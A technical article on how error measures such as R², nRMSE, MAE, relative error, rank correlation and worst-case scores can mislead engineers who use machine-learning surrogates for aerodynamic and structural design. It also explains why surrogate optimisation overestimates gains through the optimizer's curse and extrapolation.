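Chavare built this test into the design tool. In one example, an engineer asks for a maximum stress of 154 MPa and gets two panels with predicted stresses of 138.3 and 140.0 MPa, each with an error band of about 10 MPa. Simulated stresses in the first panel's family range from 105.9 to 190.4 MPa, so the prediction gives some information about that particular panel. In the second panel's family, they range only from 143.0 to 170.7 MPa. The prediction of 140.0 MPa is below that range, and the error band is twice the family's standard deviation. The tool labels this estimate as valid only for the family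 as a whole.

A surrogate this coarse can also make a generative model worse when used to train it. The shapes from Chavare's model originally changed by 8.6 mm on average between requests for the lowest and highest performance values in a family. To make the model follow requests more accurately, Chavare retrained it with a penalty whenever the surrogate's prediction for a generated panel differed from the request. The change then fell to about 0.01 mm, so the model produced practically the same panel whatever the request.

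Chavare argues that the penalty was mostly noise. The surrogate's stress error is larger than the family's spread in 57 of the 104 families, and a model that receives noisy corrections does best by producing an average panel every time. This is plausible, but Chavare reports the collapse for only one surrogate and one penalty strength. Repeating the training with a more accurate surrogate would test this explanation.

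Chavare argues that the ratio of surrogate error to the differences within a class determines whether a system like this can work at all. R² gives almost the same comparison when it is computed on the panels of a single family, because √(1 − R²) is then the RMSE divided by the family's standard deviation. So the problem with the R² values of 0.946 and 0.963 is the choice of panels used to compute them.

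### One bad prediction in 484

Even when calculated on the right designs, R² can mislead an engineer, because it averages over many designs and the engineer usually builds one. The GAOT surrogate in the race-car study has an R² of 0.987 for lift, but its average error is 5.6%, with a standard deviation of 11%. Most of its predictions are close, but it gets a handful of wings badly wrong. If it predicts that one of those wings is the best in the set, an engineer who trusts it will choose that wing.

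Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, consider a surrogate that picks the candidate with the highest predicted value from a pool. The regret of that choice is the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the chosen one. They prove that a surrogate with an R² arbitrarily close to 1 can still have the largest possible regret, because it can pick a worst candidate in the pool. They also prove that a surrogate can pick the best candidate even when its R² is arbitrarily far below zero.

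The proof of the first half is a construction, and it fits into four steps:

1. Take 484 candidates. Half have a true value of 1 and half have a true value of 0. The mean is ½, so every candidate is ½ away from it, and the squared distances add up to 484 × ¼ = 121.
2. Let the surrogate be exactly right about 483 of them. For one candidate with a true value of 0, it predicts 1.1. The squared errors add up to 1.1² = 1.21.
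3. R² is 1 − 1.21/121, which is 0.99.
4. The highest prediction in the pool is 1.1, so the surrogate picks that candidate. Its true value is 0, and no candidate is worse.

Someone who picked a candidate blindfolded would have had an even chance of getting a good one.

R² doesn't change if all the values are rescaled together, so the same pool can stand for compressor blades. Suppose the good blades have an efficiency of 0.88 and the bad ones 0.84. The surrogate predicts 0.884 for one bad blade and is exact for the rest. Its RMSE is 0.002, which most engineers would be happy with, but the blade with the highest predicted efficiency is 0.04 worse than half of the pool. The squared correlation can't be lower than R², so it is also at least 0.99.

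A larger pool raises R² further. If the one bad prediction is 1 + β and there are N candidates, R² is 1 − 4(1 + β)²/N. With the same single mistake among 48,400 candidates, R² is 0.9999. Generative models make it easy to produce pools of this size.

Two candidates are enough to prove the other half of the theorem. Suppose their true values are 0 and 1, and the surrogate predicts 0 and 3. The squared error is 4 and the squared distances from the mean add up to ½, so R² is 1 − 8, or −7, yet the surrogate still picks the right candidate. Raising the second prediction further lowers R² without limit and never changes the choice.

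Whether a surrogate picks a good design depends on where its errors fall. Ma and Zhao prove this by constructing two surrogates with the same mean squared error, one of which picks the best candidate while the other has the largest possible regret. In the pool of 484 blades, suppose another surrogate is off by 0.002 on every blade, too high on some and too low on others. It has the same RMSE as the surrogate with one bad prediction, and the same R² of 0.99. But it always recommends a good blade, because it never predicts more than 0.842 for a bad blade or less than 0.878 for a good one.

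The theorem shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. To find out, Ma and Zhao ran an experiment on three non-aerodynamic tasks for which they knew the true value of every candidate. Two involve choosing settings for a machine-learning model, with 1,152 and 576 candidates. The third is a public benchmark of 15,625 neural network designs. They fitted 432 surrogates of six types, and trained half of them only on candidates from the worse half of the pool. For each surrogate, they then repeatedly drew 100 random candidates and picked the one with the best predicted value.

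Ma and Zhao ranked the surrogates by R² and by regret, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. On the tasks with model settings, the agreement was between 0.59 and 0.80, so a higher R² was a fairly good sign of low regret. On the neural network designs, it was 0.38 for surrogates trained on a representative sample and 0.33 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.54) for the others. A measure based on checking the options the surrogates selected agreed much better with regret, at 0.89 or above on every task.

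So R² is a reasonably good guide on some problems and a poor one on others, and an engineer can't tell from its value which kind of problem they have. It is an open question whether aerodynamic design is more like the smooth settings tasks or the neural network benchmark. A family of similar wings described by a few continuous dimensions is probably more like the settings tasks, at least where the flow stays attached.

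### The case for R²

R² has an advantage over errors in physical units because it has no units and can be compared across outputs. A compressor surrogate predicts mass flow in kilograms per second, pressure ratio and efficiency, and the errors in these three aren't directly comparable. Their R² values can show that efficiency is the hardest to predict, as it was for Du and colleagues.

R² also compares the model's error with the error from predicting the average every time. If R² is 0, a model with an RMSE of 0.005 in efficiency does no better than predicting the average. Because this comparison depends on the spread of the test set, R² is misleading when the set is full of bad designs but useful when it consists of the designs the engineer has to choose between.

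Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021) argued that R² is more informative than the common error measures, including MAE, RMSE and percentage errors, for evaluating regression models. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin et al., 2026) cites that argument but recommends reporting R² with MAE and RMSE, because R² doesn't show how large the errors are. It also recommends plotting the individual errors, called residuals, against the predictions.

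Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the same type of model on two medical datasets. The average R² was 0.967 for predicting the severity of Parkinson's symptoms and 0.402 for predicting the progression of diabetes. These scores alone don't show that the first model is excellent and the second poor. The Parkinson's model could still get steadily worse for the sickest patients, and the diabetes score may be low simply because diabetes varies a lot from person to person. A residual plot can reveal the first problem and help to diagnose the second.

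Engineering surrogates have errors with this kind of structure. X-MeshGraphNet underestimates downforce where it is highest, and Chavare's stress predictions scatter more widely above about 250 MPa, where there are few panels to learn from. In both cases, the pattern was visible in a plot but not in the R² score. R² is a very good way to check whether a surrogate has learned anything at all, but the sceptics have the stronger argument when someone has to pick a design, because that decision depends on the size of the error for particular designs.

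There is also some direct evidence that R² predicts how useful a surrogate will be. In *Condition-Enhanced Generative Adversarial Network for Aerodynamic Configuration Design of Commercial Aircraft*, Yu, Kou and Zhang (2026) built a generative adversarial network for aircraft similar to the Cessna Citation X business jet, each described by 28 numbers such as wing span and sweep. This type of model trains two neural networks against each other, one that proposes designs and one that tries to tell them from real examples. Yu and colleagues also used the idea that failed on the hood panels, a penalty for designs whose lift, drag or pitching moment, as predicted by a surrogate, differed from the requested values.

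To test how good the surrogate has to be, they trained five generators that were identical except for the surrogates used in the penalty. The table lists the surrogates' average R² on validation data and the typical error this implies, as a share of the standard deviation.

| Average R² of the surrogates | Implied error, share of standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0.997 | 5% |
| 0.950 | 22% |
| 0.900 | 32% |
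| 0.799 | 45% |
| 0.499 | 71% |

Each generator then produced one aircraft for each of the same 500 requests. Yu and colleagues calculated the lift, drag and pitching moment of every aircraft with VSPAERO, the program that had also produced the training data, and compared them with the request. Accuracy generally improved with the surrogate's R². When R² was about 0.95 or higher, the penalty clearly improved accuracy for all three coefficients compared with a generator trained without it.

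This is good evidence because it evaluates the generated designs with something other than the surrogate, but it has limits. Yu and colleagues trained only one generator per level, with a single random seed, and networks of this type are known to be unstable to train. They tested nothing between 0.950 and 0.997, although the error shrinks more than fourfold between those two levels. VSPAERO is also much simpler than a RANS solver. It uses a vortex-lattice method, which represents the wings and tail as thin sheets of vortices. On one aircraft, its lift predictions were within about 10% of a RANS simulation on average, and its drag predictions were further off. The R² values therefore measure how closely the surrogates match VSPAERO.

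Yu and colleagues present 0.95 as an observation about their own aircraft and training setup, and say that it isn't a universal threshold. Chavare's hood panels support that caution, because two of the three surrogate scores were also around 0.95, yet the generator trained against that surrogate stopped responding to requests altogether. Yu and colleagues' requests range across the whole collection of aircraft, so the standard deviation behind their R² reflects the differences that the generator has to produce. Most of the standard deviation behind Chavare's R² comes from differences between families, which the generator never had to produce.

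## What nRMSE, MAE, relative error and rank correlation show

An engineer can't tell from an R² of 0.92 for efficiency whether a blade with a predicted efficiency of 0.880 might really reach 0.878 or only 0.860. Papers therefore usually report other measures alongside R². Most of these are calculated from each design's error, which is the predicted value minus the solver's value. They differ in how they combine the errors and what they divide by.

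### Root-mean-square error and its scale

The RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count extra. Dividing it by a scale removes the units:

nRMSE = RMSE / scale

nRMSE gives the typical size of the error relative to a scale, commonly the range, mean or standard deviation of the reference values. It is hard to interpret unless the author states which one was used.

One published prediction shows how much the choice matters. Keum and Warey (2026), in *Adapting Automotive Aerodynamics Surrogates to New Vehicle Families via Transfer Learning*, describe a surrogate from General Motors that predicts the air pressure and friction all over a car's surface. For one small crossover, its pressure RMSE was 19.5 Pa. Keum and Warey divide by the range, the highest pressure on the car minus the lowest, and get 0.68%. They also give an R² of 0.992 for the same surface. These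 figures imply a range of about 2,900 Pa and a standard deviation of about 220 Pa, so the same error could appear in a paper as any of these percentages:

| Scale | Size | nRMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric pressure | about 101,000 Pa | 0.02% |
| Range over the car's surface | about 2,900 Pa | 0.68% |
| Standard deviation over the surface | about 220 Pa | 8.9% |

The range depends on only two points, the highest and the lowest. On this car it is about 13 standard deviations wide, while Keum and Warey's pressure colour maps run only from −300 to 300 Pa. A single extreme value at a sharp edge can widen the range and lower the nRMSE even if the predictions stay the same.

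If RMSE is divided by the standard deviation of the reference values, the resulting nRMSE equals √(1 − R²) and gives no information beyond R². If it is divided by their range instead, the conversion depends on how the values are distributed. For evenly spread values, the range is √12, or about 3.46, standard deviations.

For their compressor, Du and colleagues report an R² of 0.9158 between target and solver efficiency, which means an RMSE of 0.29 standard deviations. They also report an nRMSE below 9%, which rules out the standard deviation as the scale, since that would give 29%. Dividing by the range, which is 3.46 standard deviations, gives 8.4%, which fits.

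Dividing the RMSE by the mean would also keep the nRMSE below 9%, but 9% would then be a strangely loose bound. If the efficiencies run from 0.84 to 0.90, the RMSE is about 0.005, or 0.6% of the mean. For mass flow, the RMSE is 0.15 standard deviations, so it would reach 9% of the mean only if the standard deviation were 60% of the mean. For an average of 15 kg/s, that is a standard deviation of 9 kg/s, which is far too much for variations on one rotor.

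Dividing the RMSE by the range also fits the other two comparisons. Between surrogate and solver, the R² of 0.9184 corresponds to an nRMSE of 8.2% if the values are spread evenly over the range, slightly above the reported bound of 8%. If the range were 3.6 standard deviations, this nRMSE would fall to 7.9%, and the one between target and solver would be 8.1%, still below its bound of 9%. Between target and surrogate, an nRMSE below 2% of the range implies an R² above 0.995, and Du and colleagues report more than 0.99. The RMSE was therefore almost certainly divided by the range, and an nRMSE of about 8% describes the same error as 29% of a standard deviation.

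### Mean absolute error against the difference that matters

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs:

MAE = mean of |predicted − true|

It shows how far off a prediction is on average, in the units of the quantity, so a designer can compare it directly with the smallest difference worth having. Take a surrogate for wing drag with an MAE of 3 drag counts. For a wing with 250 counts this is about 1%, which looks excellent. But a designer usually wants to know which of two wings has less drag. If the errors follow a normal distribution and are independent between wings, the surrogate puts the two in the wrong order this often:

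| True difference in drag | Wrong order |
|---|---|
| 2 counts | 35% |
| 5 counts | 17% |
| 10 counts | 3% |

Real odds may be better for two similar wings, because the surrogate probably makes similar errors on both and the shared part cancels.

An average error can also hide a large error on a single wing. Suppose one surrogate is off by 3 counts on each of 100 wings, and another is off by 2 counts on 99 of them and by 102 on the last. Both have an MAE of 3 counts, but their RMSEs are 3.0 and 10.4 counts because squaring gives the 102-count error more weight.

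The ratio of RMSE to MAE is therefore a quick check for outliers. It is 1 when all errors have the same size and about 1.25 when they follow a normal distribution around zero. For one family of large SUVs, the most accurate surrogate that Keum and Warey tested had an MAE of 9.2 N and an RMSE of 11.9 N in total drag. The ratio is 1.29, so it is unlikely that a few cars had very large errors. The second surrogate in the wing example has a ratio of 3.5, which suggests outliers.

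### Relative error and its denominator

The absolute relative error (ARE) of one prediction is its error as a share of the true value:

ARE = |predicted − true| / |true|

Papers usually average relative error over all designs. It suits quantities that vary a lot in size, since an error of 1 kg/s matters more at 5 kg/s than at 500 kg/s. It misleads when the value is large for reasons unrelated to the design.

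Mean ARE can be low for efficiency even when the predictions don't distinguish one blade from another. If the blades' efficiencies are spread evenly from 0.84 to 0.90, guessing 0.87 for every blade gives a mean absolute error of 0.015 and a mean ARE of only 1.7%, but R² is 0.

If a blade has an efficiency of 0.88, an error of 0.01 is a relative error of 1.1%. But the designer's job is to reduce the 12% of the input work that the blade loses, and the same error is about 8% of that loss.

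Du and colleagues' system reports its misses as percentages of the target. For one of its four recommended blades, the misses are −0.73% for efficiency and −1.98% for pressure ratio. The efficiency miss equals about 5% of the losses that the target allowed. The pressure ratio is 1.588, where the target was 1.620. Because a ratio of 1 means no compression, the blade's pressure rise is 0.588 instead of 0.620, also about 5% short.

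Keum and Warey's pressure results show the same effect on a larger scale. Their most accurate surrogates had an average relative pressure error of about 0.03%. Without any training on the new vehicle family, the average error was still only 0.14%, but Keum and Warey call those predictions unusable for engineering design. An RMSE of about 27 Pa and a relative error of 0.03% imply typical pressures of about 90,000 Pa, so the denominator evidently includes atmospheric pressure, which pushes equally on all sides of the car and contributes nothing to its drag.

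Relative error can become very large when the true value is close to zero. If an airfoil at a small angle has a lift coefficient of 0.002 and the surrogate predicts 0.012, the relative error is 500%. The same error of 0.01 on a lift coefficient of 0.5 would be 2%. If 99 other airfoils have a relative error of 2%, this one raises the mean from 2% to about 7%, although its absolute error may be no larger than theirs. A common remedy is to divide the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the absolute true values, so that no single small value serves as the denominator.

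### How a good pressure field can give bad drag

For a surrogate that predicts pressure and friction, the force is a sum over the surface, which Bleeker, Dorfer and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralCFD*, write as

F = ∮ (−(p − p∞) n + τ) dS

Here p is the pressure at a point on the surface, p∞ is the pressure far away, n is the direction pointing straight out of the surface, and τ is the friction. Because n points forwards at the front of a car and backwards at the rear, pressure pushes the two ends in opposite directions. Most of this force cancels, and drag is what remains.

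The effect of a pressure error on drag therefore depends on where the error is. For example, an SUV might have a frontal area of 2.5 m² and a drag of 400 N. If a surrogate predicts a pressure 20 Pa too high everywhere, its RMSE is 20 Pa, but its drag is correct because the extra force on the front cancels the extra force on the rear. If another surrogate is exact everywhere except on the rear, where its pressure is 20 Pa too low, it overestimates the drag by 20 × 2.5 = 50 N, or 12.5%. Its RMSE is only about 8 Pa if the rear makes up a sixth of the surface.

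The real surrogates show a milder version of this. Keum and Warey report pressure and drag errors for two cars, each predicted by two models. One model was trained on the car's family. The other was trained on other families, then adapted with 20 simulations from the car's family.

| Car | Model | Pressure RMSE | Drag error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small crossover | Trained on its family | 19.5 Pa | 0.43 N |
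| Large SUV | Trained on its family | 21.5 Pa | 3.9 N |
| Small crossover | Adapted to its family | 27.8 Pa | 7.5 N |
| Large SUV | Adapted to its family | 26.8 Pa | 18.7 N |

The largest pressure error is 1.4 times the smallest, while the largest drag error is 43 times the smallest. Each error is for a single car, so part of the variation is chance, but an engineer who runs a surrogate on one car faces the same chance variation.

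Errors over a whole family can be just as misleading. When Keum and Warey retrained only the last layers of the network, the pressure nRMSE for another family of large SUVs was 0.75%, the lowest of the five families, but the R² for pressure drag was −5.04. The low nRMSE is probably due in part to a wide pressure range, since the same family ranked third of five by relative error. The 0.75% figure is also doubtful, because the paper gives both 0.49% and 1.46% for what appears to be the same run of a different training method on this family.

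Among different types of network, more accurate fields do not reliably give more accurate forces. Koren, Hofmann and Kissas (2026), in *METRO*, tested more than ten types on simulated airfoils. PointNet had a surface error of 0.0996 and a lift error of 20%, while Geo-FNO had a lower surface error, 0.0301, but a lift error of 62%.

Drag is usually harder to predict than lift because much of an airfoil's drag comes from friction, while its lift comes mostly from pressure. Friction equals the air's viscosity times the rate at which the air's speed changes with distance from the surface, and that change happens in a very thin layer. A surrogate that smooths out this layer slightly can get the friction badly wrong.

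In the airfoil competition analysed by Yagoubi and colleagues, the organisers' baseline, a simple neural network, had a relative drag error about 45 times its relative lift error. The team that won third prize gave its network an extra input marking the region next to the airfoil's surface. When the team removed this input, the drag error rose sixfold, while the lift error rose by only about a third.

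### Putting designs in the right order

Someone who has to choose one of 100 blades mainly needs to know which is best. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well a surrogate orders designs. To calculate it, rank the n designs by their true values and again by their predictions, and take the difference d between the two ranks of each design. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

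Rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. A constant offset in the predictions doesn't change it, so it is suitable for choosing among designs but not for checking whether a design meets a target.

Yagoubi and colleagues argue that many optimisation methods depend on correct ranking, and that poor ranking can mislead the choice of design even when absolute errors are low. For example, if three wings have 250, 251 and 252 drag counts and a surrogate predicts 252, 251 and 250, its MAE is only 1.3 counts, but it ranks the wings in reverse order (ρ = −1) and recommends the one with the most drag.

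In the competition, the baseline had a rank correlation of 0.957 for lift and −0.04 for drag. The third-prize entry reached 0.997 for lift but only 0.10 for drag. Using either surrogate to find the airfoil with the least drag would have worked little better than picking at random.

The competition's score partly hid this. It gave up to two points for each of four physical measures, the relative error and rank correlation for both lift and drag. The third-prize entry failed completely at ranking drag and lost two of these eight points.

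The overall score also rewarded speed, so the winning entry scored 84.68 and the solver, whose results were the reference for accuracy, scored 82.5. The solver lost points only for being slow. A combined score is useful for awarding prizes, but an engineer needs to see the separate numbers.

A surrogate can have a high rank correlation for lift without predicting lift accurately. The airfoil simulations cover many angles of attack, and lift rises steadily with the angle until the airfoil stalls, whatever its shape, so a surrogate that has learned this trend will rank lift well. Transolver, one of the networks that Koren and colleagues tested, had a rank correlation of 0.998 for lift with a lift error of 10%. At Reynolds numbers outside its training range, the correlation was still 0.990, but the error was 30%. Koren and colleagues say that correct ranking is often worth more than numerical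 precision in industrial design, which is reasonable for drawing up a shortlist, but a designer who needs a certain lift could miss it by 30%. These correlations also do not show how well Transolver would rank different airfoils at the same angle.

Spearman's formula also treats every place in the ranking alike, though the designer cares mostly about the top. Suppose a surrogate orders 100 blades perfectly, except that it puts the worst blade first. That blade moves 99 places and each of the others moves one, so the sum of d² is 99² + 99 = 9,900, and ρ is 0.94. With 1,000 blades and the same mistake, ρ rises to 0.994, although in both cases a designer who chose the top-ranked blade would get the worst one.

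### Scoring the worst case

The organisers of a 2025 competition at ONERA, the French aerospace research agency, combined R² with a worst-case error. Contestants had to predict the pressure and three components of friction at 260,774 points on the surface of an airliner model. The shape stayed the same, but the speed, angle of attack and air pressure varied, giving conditions from slow, smooth flow to near-stall and to speeds at which shock waves form on the wing. Contestants had 312 simulations for training, and the organisers tested the surrogates on others they kept hidden.

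Salesses, Sainvitu and Benamara (2026), in *Neural Field Ensembles for Aerodynamic Surface Prediction*, describe the winning entry and the scoring, which works as follows for each of the four quantities:

1. For each test simulation, add up the absolute errors over all surface points and divide by the sum of the absolute true values.
2. Take the largest result among the test simulations.
3. Average the four largest results to get the worst-case error.

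The score is then

5 × R² + 5 × (1 − worst-case error)

and a perfect surrogate would get 10. Because step 1 divides sums, the many points where friction is close to zero can't inflate the result.

The two halves of the score, R² and worst-case error, can move separately. When Salesses and colleagues enlarged their network, R² for one friction component improved from 0.931 to 0.960, but its worst-case error worsened from 0.393 to 0.471. They then changed the training loss from squared error to squared relative error. Average R² barely moved, from 0.965 to 0.967, while the worst-case error fell from 0.276 to 0.251. Almost all the gain in score came from the lower worst-case error, so R² alone would have shown almost no benefit.

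The winner's final entry averaged 20 networks trained on different portions of the data. It scored 8.81, with an R² of 0.973 and a worst-case error of 0.210, compared with 8.64, 0.956 and 0.228 for the organisers' best baseline. In the winner's worst cases, errors added up to about a fifth of the true values, and to almost a third (0.315) for one friction component, where the baseline was marginally better at 0.314. Despite its high R², the baseline misplaced or blurred the shock wave on the upper wing in some conditions.

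Adding test simulations can raise a worst-case error but never lower it, so values from test sets of different sizes aren't comparable. The error also depends on a single simulation per quantity, and that simulation may itself be poor. The organisers halved the weight of less trustworthy simulations when computing R², but the formula for the worst-case error has no such weight. And because step 1 averages over the whole aircraft, a badly placed shock on a small part of the wing may barely affect the error.

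### Plotting errors against values

Each of these measures reduces all the errors to one number, while a residual plot shows each error against the true or predicted value. If the surrogate is unbiased, the points form a level band around zero. A constant offset moves the whole band up or down, and a scale error tilts it.

Keum and Warey applied a surrogate to a family of large SUVs that was not in its training data. Their plot of predicted against true drag shows strong bias. The predictions had an MAE of 75.9 N, nearly a fifth of a typical drag of about 400 N, and an R² of −5.27.

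The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how much of this error is a constant offset. Later results for the same family imply that its drag has a standard deviation of about 33 N, so an R² of −5.27 means an RMSE of about 83 N. That is only 9% above the MAE, whereas it would be about 25% above if the errors were scattered around zero. An offset of about 76 N with a scatter of about 33 N fits both the RMSE and the MAE. Subtracting the offset would remove most of the error, but the remaining scatter is about as large as the standard deviation of the drag itself. The corrected surrogate would therefore still be no better than predicting the average drag for every car.

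Liu and colleagues recommend plotting a surrogate's errors against its predictions rather than against the solver's values. A surrogate trained to minimise squared error pulls its predictions towards the average when the result is uncertain. For a blade whose efficiency is 0.02 above average, an ideal surrogate with an R² of 0.90 predicts about 0.002 too low. Even an ideal surrogate's errors therefore slope downwards when plotted against the solver's values. Plotted against the predictions, errors show no slope unless the surrogate has a real bias.

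Plots are also useful before training. The team that won the airfoil competition plotted drag against lift for its 103 training simulations and found one far from the trend of the others. The team removed it, suspecting that it was unusual or that the solver had not converged.

The table lists the question that each measure answers and what it can miss.

| Measure | Question it answers | Blind spot |
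|---|---|---|
| nRMSE | How large is the typical error compared with a chosen scale? | A wide range or a large mean makes any error look small |
| MAE | How far off is a prediction on average, in physical units? | A few very large errors |
| Mean relative error | How large is the error as a share of the true value? | Flatters quantities far from zero, such as efficiency, and explodes near zero |
| Surface-field error | How close is the predicted pressure or friction at each point? | Whether the errors cancel or add up in the force |
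| Rank correlation | Does the surrogate put the designs in the right order? | The size of the errors, and mistakes at the top of the list |
| Worst-case error | How bad is the least accurate prediction in the test set? | Everything except one case, which may be a faulty simulation |
| Plot of error against value | Does the error change with the value? | Gives no single number for comparing surrogates |

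## Why surrogates do worse on the designs an optimiser picks

The error measures in the previous section are usually averages over a test set that researchers assembled before anyone searched for a good design. In design work, a search program called an optimiser scores hundreds or thousands of shapes with the surrogate and returns the one with the best score. The surrogate's error on that shape is usually larger than its average error, and usually makes the shape look better than it is.

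Surrogates do worse on the designs an optimiser picks partly because choosing the best predicted score favours designs whose prediction errors make them look better than they are. The rest of the cause is extrapolation, because a search tends to move towards shapes unlike the training data.

### The best score usually contains a lucky error

Suppose 1,000 blades all have a true efficiency of 0.880. The surrogate's error on each blade is drawn at random from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.005. The average of the 1,000 predictions is then almost exactly 0.880.

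The highest prediction is too high. The largest of 1,000 random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-ranked blade has a predicted efficiency of about 0.896. The solver would give 0.880 for it, as for every other blade. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse. It occurs even with an unbiased surrogate, as long as the predictions contain errors and someone picks the design with the best score.

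The overestimate grows with the number of candidates:

| Equally good candidates | Average overestimate of the top one, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 |

Real candidates differ in quality, which helps, because a high score is then partly deserved. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed and unrelated, the share of the top candidate's predicted lead that is real is t²/(t² + s²), where t is the standard deviation of the true values and s that of the errors. With 1,000 blades and an error of 0.005, the top blade's lead over the average blade works out like this:

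| Standard deviation of true efficiency | Predicted lead | Real lead | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.067 | 0.063 | 94% |
| 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 50% |
| 0.00125 | 0.017 | 0.001 | 6% |

Selection does little harm in the first row, which resembles an early search through a varied pool. The last row resembles the end of an optimisation, when all the remaining candidates are good and nearly alike. There the surrogate still predicts a sizeable advantage for the design it picks, but almost all of that advantage is prediction error.

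Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the second row, an engineer would halve the top blade's predicted lead. To do this, the engineer needs a fair idea of how large the surrogate's errors are on these candidates, which usually means running the solver on some of them.

The arithmetic also assumes that the candidates' errors are independent. Similar shapes tend to have similar errors, so a thousand small variations on one blade behave more like a few dozen independent draws, or fewer. If the 1,000 blades fell into ten groups and all the blades in a group had the same error, the overestimate would be only 1.5 standard deviations.

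### Searching past the training data

Extrapolation can cause trouble even if the surrogate has no random error. Suppose the airfoils in a training set have thicknesses between 12% and 16% of their length, and drag falls by 5 counts for each percentage point of thickness removed, from 120 counts at 16% to 100 at 12%. A surrogate that learns this trend perfectly has zero error on test airfoils from the same range.

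An optimiser that may go as thin as 7% will do so, because the surrogate continues the trend and predicts 75 counts. But suppose that the flow over the real airfoil starts to break away from the surface below 10%, and that the drag at 7% is 130 counts. No training airfoil was thin enough for this to happen, so the surrogate had no way to learn it. (These numbers are invented.)

Random test shapes rarely expose this problem, but an optimiser's search leads to it. The predicted performance of a shape is its true performance plus the surrogate's error, so each step that raises the prediction raises at least one of them. Early on, there is usually a lot of true performance to gain, so most steps are real improvements. Near the true optimum, small changes to the shape hardly affect true performance, so the remaining steps mostly increase the error.

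### What the search predicted and what CFD found

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University measured this gap for airfoils in *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization*. They tried to delay drag divergence, the steep rise in drag that occurs when shock waves on the wing strengthen near the speed of sound, by minimising average drag at six speeds from Mach 0.71 to 0.76 (71% to 76% of the speed of sound). The lift coefficient was fixed at 0.824, and constraints on area, thickness and pitching moment kept the airfoils practical.

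The surrogate was trained on 17,386 RANS simulations of 1,420 airfoils, with 18% of them held back for testing. For every candidate, the solver first computed the flow at the cruise condition. The surrogate then predicted drag at the other speeds from the shape and, unusually, this flow. On test airfoils, its average error in the six-speed drag was 0.96 counts.

The optimiser was an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of designs and repeatedly mutates, mixes and selects them. Each search started with 64 airfoils and scored 32 more in each of 50 rounds, for a total of 1,664 designs. Yang and colleagues ran searches from a standard airfoil, RAE 2822, and from two thinner versions of it. The thinnest was outside the training data. They ran each search five times with different random seeds, then simulated the designs that the surrogate rated best.

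The table gives the average reduction in drag, in counts, relative to the starting airfoil. The last column comes from a search that used the solver for every evaluation.

| Starting airfoil | Surrogate's prediction | CFD result | Search with CFD only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% thick, outside the training data | 22.6 | 12.7 | 33.5 |
| 10% thick | 19.8 | 16.0 | 23.4 |
| Original RAE 2822 | 92.9 | 65.4 | 91.5 |

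The surrogate overestimated the reduction by 9.9, 3.8 and 27.5 counts, against a test error of about 1. In the first and last cases it apparently did so in all five runs, because the mean absolute error equals the difference between the two averages, which happens only if every error has the same sign.

A rough calculation shows how much of the gap selection alone could explain. If the test errors follow a normal distribution, an average error of 0.96 counts means a standard deviation of about 1.2. The best-looking of 1,664 equally good designs would then appear about 3.4 standard deviations, or 4 counts, better than it is. This is roughly an upper limit, because the designs in the search differed in quality and many were near-copies of each other. Selection alone could therefore account for the 3.8 counts in the middle row, but not for the 9.9 or 27.5 in the others. In those two cases, the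 surrogate must have been much less accurate on the designs the search reached than on the test airfoils.

The largest error occurred for the original RAE 2822, not for the thin airfoil outside the training data. Yang and colleagues suggest that the RAE 2822's higher starting drag may be the reason, and they also credit the cruise simulation with making the thin airfoil easier to predict. Whatever the reason, a starting shape that resembles the training data evidently doesn't guarantee that the final shape will too.

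Running the solver on the final designs recovered only a little of the loss. When Yang and colleagues simulated all 32 airfoils in the last round and kept the best, the reductions rose from 12.7 to 15.3 counts, from 16.0 to 17.9 and from 65.4 to 69.9. The gains were small because the surrogate had led most of the population to the same region, which left no much better design among the 32.

### Optimising the pessimistic end of an interval

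Yang and colleagues' remedy was to change the quantity that the optimiser minimises. They built a second surrogate that gives a range for the drag as well as a single value:

1. A neural network compresses the airfoil's shape and cruise flow into 18 numbers. For each of them it outputs a mean and a spread.
2. The program draws 16 random versions of the 18 numbers and predicts the drag for each version.
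3. The average of the 16 predictions is the estimate. Their standard deviation indicates how unsure the surrogate is.
4. The program adds a multiple of this standard deviation to the average to get the upper end of the interval. Yang and colleagues chose the multiple so that the true drag lay above the upper end for 5% of the training cases and below the lower end for another 5%.

The optimiser then looks for the airfoil whose predicted drag range has the lowest upper end. If one airfoil has a predicted drag of 146 counts and an upper end of 158, and another has 150 and 153, an ordinary search selects the first and the pessimistic search selects the second. The first airfoil may be better, but its lower predicted drag is also more likely to be wrong.

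On test airfoils the second surrogate was exactly as accurate as the first, with an average error of 0.96 counts, so any difference in the search results comes from the interval. These are the reductions, again in counts:

| Starting airfoil | Prediction | CFD result | CFD gain over the ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% thick | 33.2 | 26.9 | 14.2 |
| 10% thick | 20.9 | 22.7 | 6.7 |
| Original RAE 2822 | 91.6 | 87.5 | 22.1 |

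For the original RAE 2822, both searches ended with nearly the same predicted reduction, but the pessimistic search found a far better airfoil. In the 10% case, the surrogate even underestimated the improvement.

The evidence for these gains is less solid than the averages suggest. If the spreads that Yang and colleagues report across the five runs are standard errors, as they describe them, each gain is only about 0.9 to 1.3 times its own standard error, so no single case would be convincing. However, all three cases show a gain, and the same study found similar results for buffet, the shaking that unstable shock waves cause. The pessimistic search reduced the surrogate's average error on the final designs in all six buffet cases, by between 8% and 70%.

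The headline figure of a 1.47 times greater drag reduction is the average of three ratios for the best airfoil in the final round (1.89, 1.27 and 1.25), so the thinnest airfoil contributes most of the excess over 1.

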